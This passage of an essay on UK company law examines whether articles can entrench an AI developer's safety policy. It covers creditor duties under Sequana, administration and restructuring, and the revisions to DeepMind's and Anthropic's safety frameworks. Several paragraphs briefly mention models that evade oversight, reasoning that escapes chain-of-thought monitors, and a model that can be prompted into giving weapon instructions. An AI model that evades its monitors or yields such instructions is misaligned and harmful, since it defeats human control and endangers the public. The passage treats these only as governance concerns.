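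BTI lost. The court accepted that directors must sometimes consider creditors' interests, but held that a real risk of future insolvency is not enough to trigger this duty. According to the majority, the duty arises when directors know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. They must then balance creditors' interests against shareholders', giving creditors more weight as the company's finances worsen. Once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, creditors' interests come first.

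For a developer that loses money every month, it matters whether insolvency is probable or only a risk. Suppose it has £40 million left and spends £10 million a month, and the university needs three months to test its new model. It will have £10 million when the report arrives. If investors are likely to provide more money at that point, insolvency is probably not yet the likely outcome, and the directors need not put creditors ahead of the safety policy.

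Now the investors say they will provide nothing unless the model is on sale next week. Insolvency may have become probable, and the creditors would be better off if the company released the model. A clause that puts safety ahead of profit helps the directors less here, because section 172 makes their duty to pursue the company's purposes subject to the rules that protect creditors. The safety article, by contrast, limits what the directors may do, whatever they think is best, and *Sequana* does not permit them to ignore it.

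The pressure would instead fall on the reviewer and the charity. The directors could tell them that unless they allow an early release, the company will fail and its models will be sold to the highest bidder. This may be true, and a reviewer who cares only about safety might reasonably prefer one rushed release by a company with a safety policy to a sale of the models to a company without one.

If the company fails, an administrator may take control. This insolvency specialist manages the company mainly in the interests of its creditors and can sell its models. The charity could argue that its veto over sales still applies, but it would probably lose, because the administrator's power to sell comes from the Insolvency Act, not the articles. The university would need the administrator's consent or a court's permission to start a claim. As an unsecured creditor, it might then receive only a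 few pence for each pound of the £15 million.

A court can also override the charity before that stage. Since 2020, a company in financial difficulty has been able to propose a restructuring plan, which the court may approve even if a whole class of members or creditors votes against it. One condition is that the plan would leave that class no worse off than the most likely alternative. If the alternative is a liquidation in which the safety share is worthless, the charity might struggle to show that losing its veto makes it worse off.

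The liabilities of Stability AI's British company exceeded its assets by about £41.7 million at the end of 2024, according to Endole. A company can trade for years in that position if its owners keep supporting it, but it then depends heavily on what they want. For a lock on safety policy to survive a bad year, the developer probably needs enough cash to complete its tests without asking anyone for more.

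### The case against locking anything

A lock that stops all these people also stops a board that wants to fix a bad rule. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and some of the changes corrected what now look like weaknesses. In February 2025 the company recommended a basic level of security for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. In April 2026 it added protection against insiders and better-funded attackers.

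An old minimum standard would not have stopped the company from doing more, but some fixed rules can become misleading. Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework proposed automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of models that might undermine human control, but accepted that this would stop being adequate once a model could reason in ways a monitor could not follow. A developer that had entrenched the monitoring requirement could keep complying with it after it had become useless, and tell the public that it was following its safety article.

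A fixed rule can also prolong a danger. Suppose the developer discovers that its current model will give instructions for making a weapon if a user phrases the request in a certain way. The developer has a safer replacement, but the deed prevents it from releasing any new model until the university has tested that model for three months. The company could withdraw the old model, but that would disrupt any hospitals that rely on it. The deed should let the university approve an urgent replacement within a few days.

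Vaguer wording avoids these problems but is much harder to enforce. DeepMind's April 2026 framework has a threshold for models that understand their situation and can evade oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control. The GovAI staff member's critique calls this threshold vague and points out that the framework does not explain which tests would show that a model had reached it. A judge deciding whether a company's model had reached the threshold would hear experts on both sides and would probably leave the decision to the board.

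DeepMind also raises the wider objection that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones. A British company could lock itself into excellent security while thieves copied an equally capable model from a less secure rival. That is a good reason to want legislation as well, and perhaps to let the reviewer consider what rivals have already released. It does not justify leaving that judgment to the board, which would profit from deciding that a release no longer matters.

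### Lock the procedure and leave the thresholds adjustable

The best way to avoid outdated rules is to entrench who decides and how, while keeping the technical thresholds in a policy that can change. The safety article above does this by requiring a policy and giving an independent reviewer a veto over weakening it. The article does not mention biology, hacking or any particular test.

A judge can enforce a rule like that without understanding AI, because the judge only has to check whether the reviewer signed before the change took effect. The GovAI staff member identified details missing from DeepMind's framework, such as who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. These are also matters of procedure, so a company could put them in its articles without predicting what its models will be able to do in 2030.

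The arrangement must also allow the policy to change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists new versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, three in ten weeks. A company that had to win 90% of its members' votes each time could not have changed its policy that often. A reviewer could approve uncontroversial changes in a few days, and the board could make the policy stricter without approval.

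However, a procedure guarantees only that someone else considers the change. The reviewer may be too friendly with the company or lack the expertise to challenge it. The charity can replace a weak reviewer, but only if it notices the problem. The articles should therefore require the reviewer to publish reasons for each decision, except for details that would help someone misuse a model.

Gradual weakening is harder to prevent. A board might ask to raise a threshold by 5%, then by another 5% a few months later, each time with a plausible explanation. After ten such changes the threshold would be about 63% higher, even though the reviewer had never approved a large increase. The articles could require the reviewer to compare every proposal with both the original policy and the latest version. If the overall change was large, the charity would also have to consent.

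A few substantive rules may still be worth entrenching if they depend on a finding made by someone other than the company. For example, the articles could prohibit the release of any model that the reviewer believes would give a novice substantial help in making a weapon capable of mass casualties. The reviewer could change the tests as the science improved, but the board could not decide that this risk had become acceptable. That rule would give the reviewer a lot of power, and a mistaken finding could cost the company a product worth hundreds of millions of pounds. The company should therefore be able to ask for a second opinion, provided the charity chooses who gives it and the model stays unreleased in the meantime.
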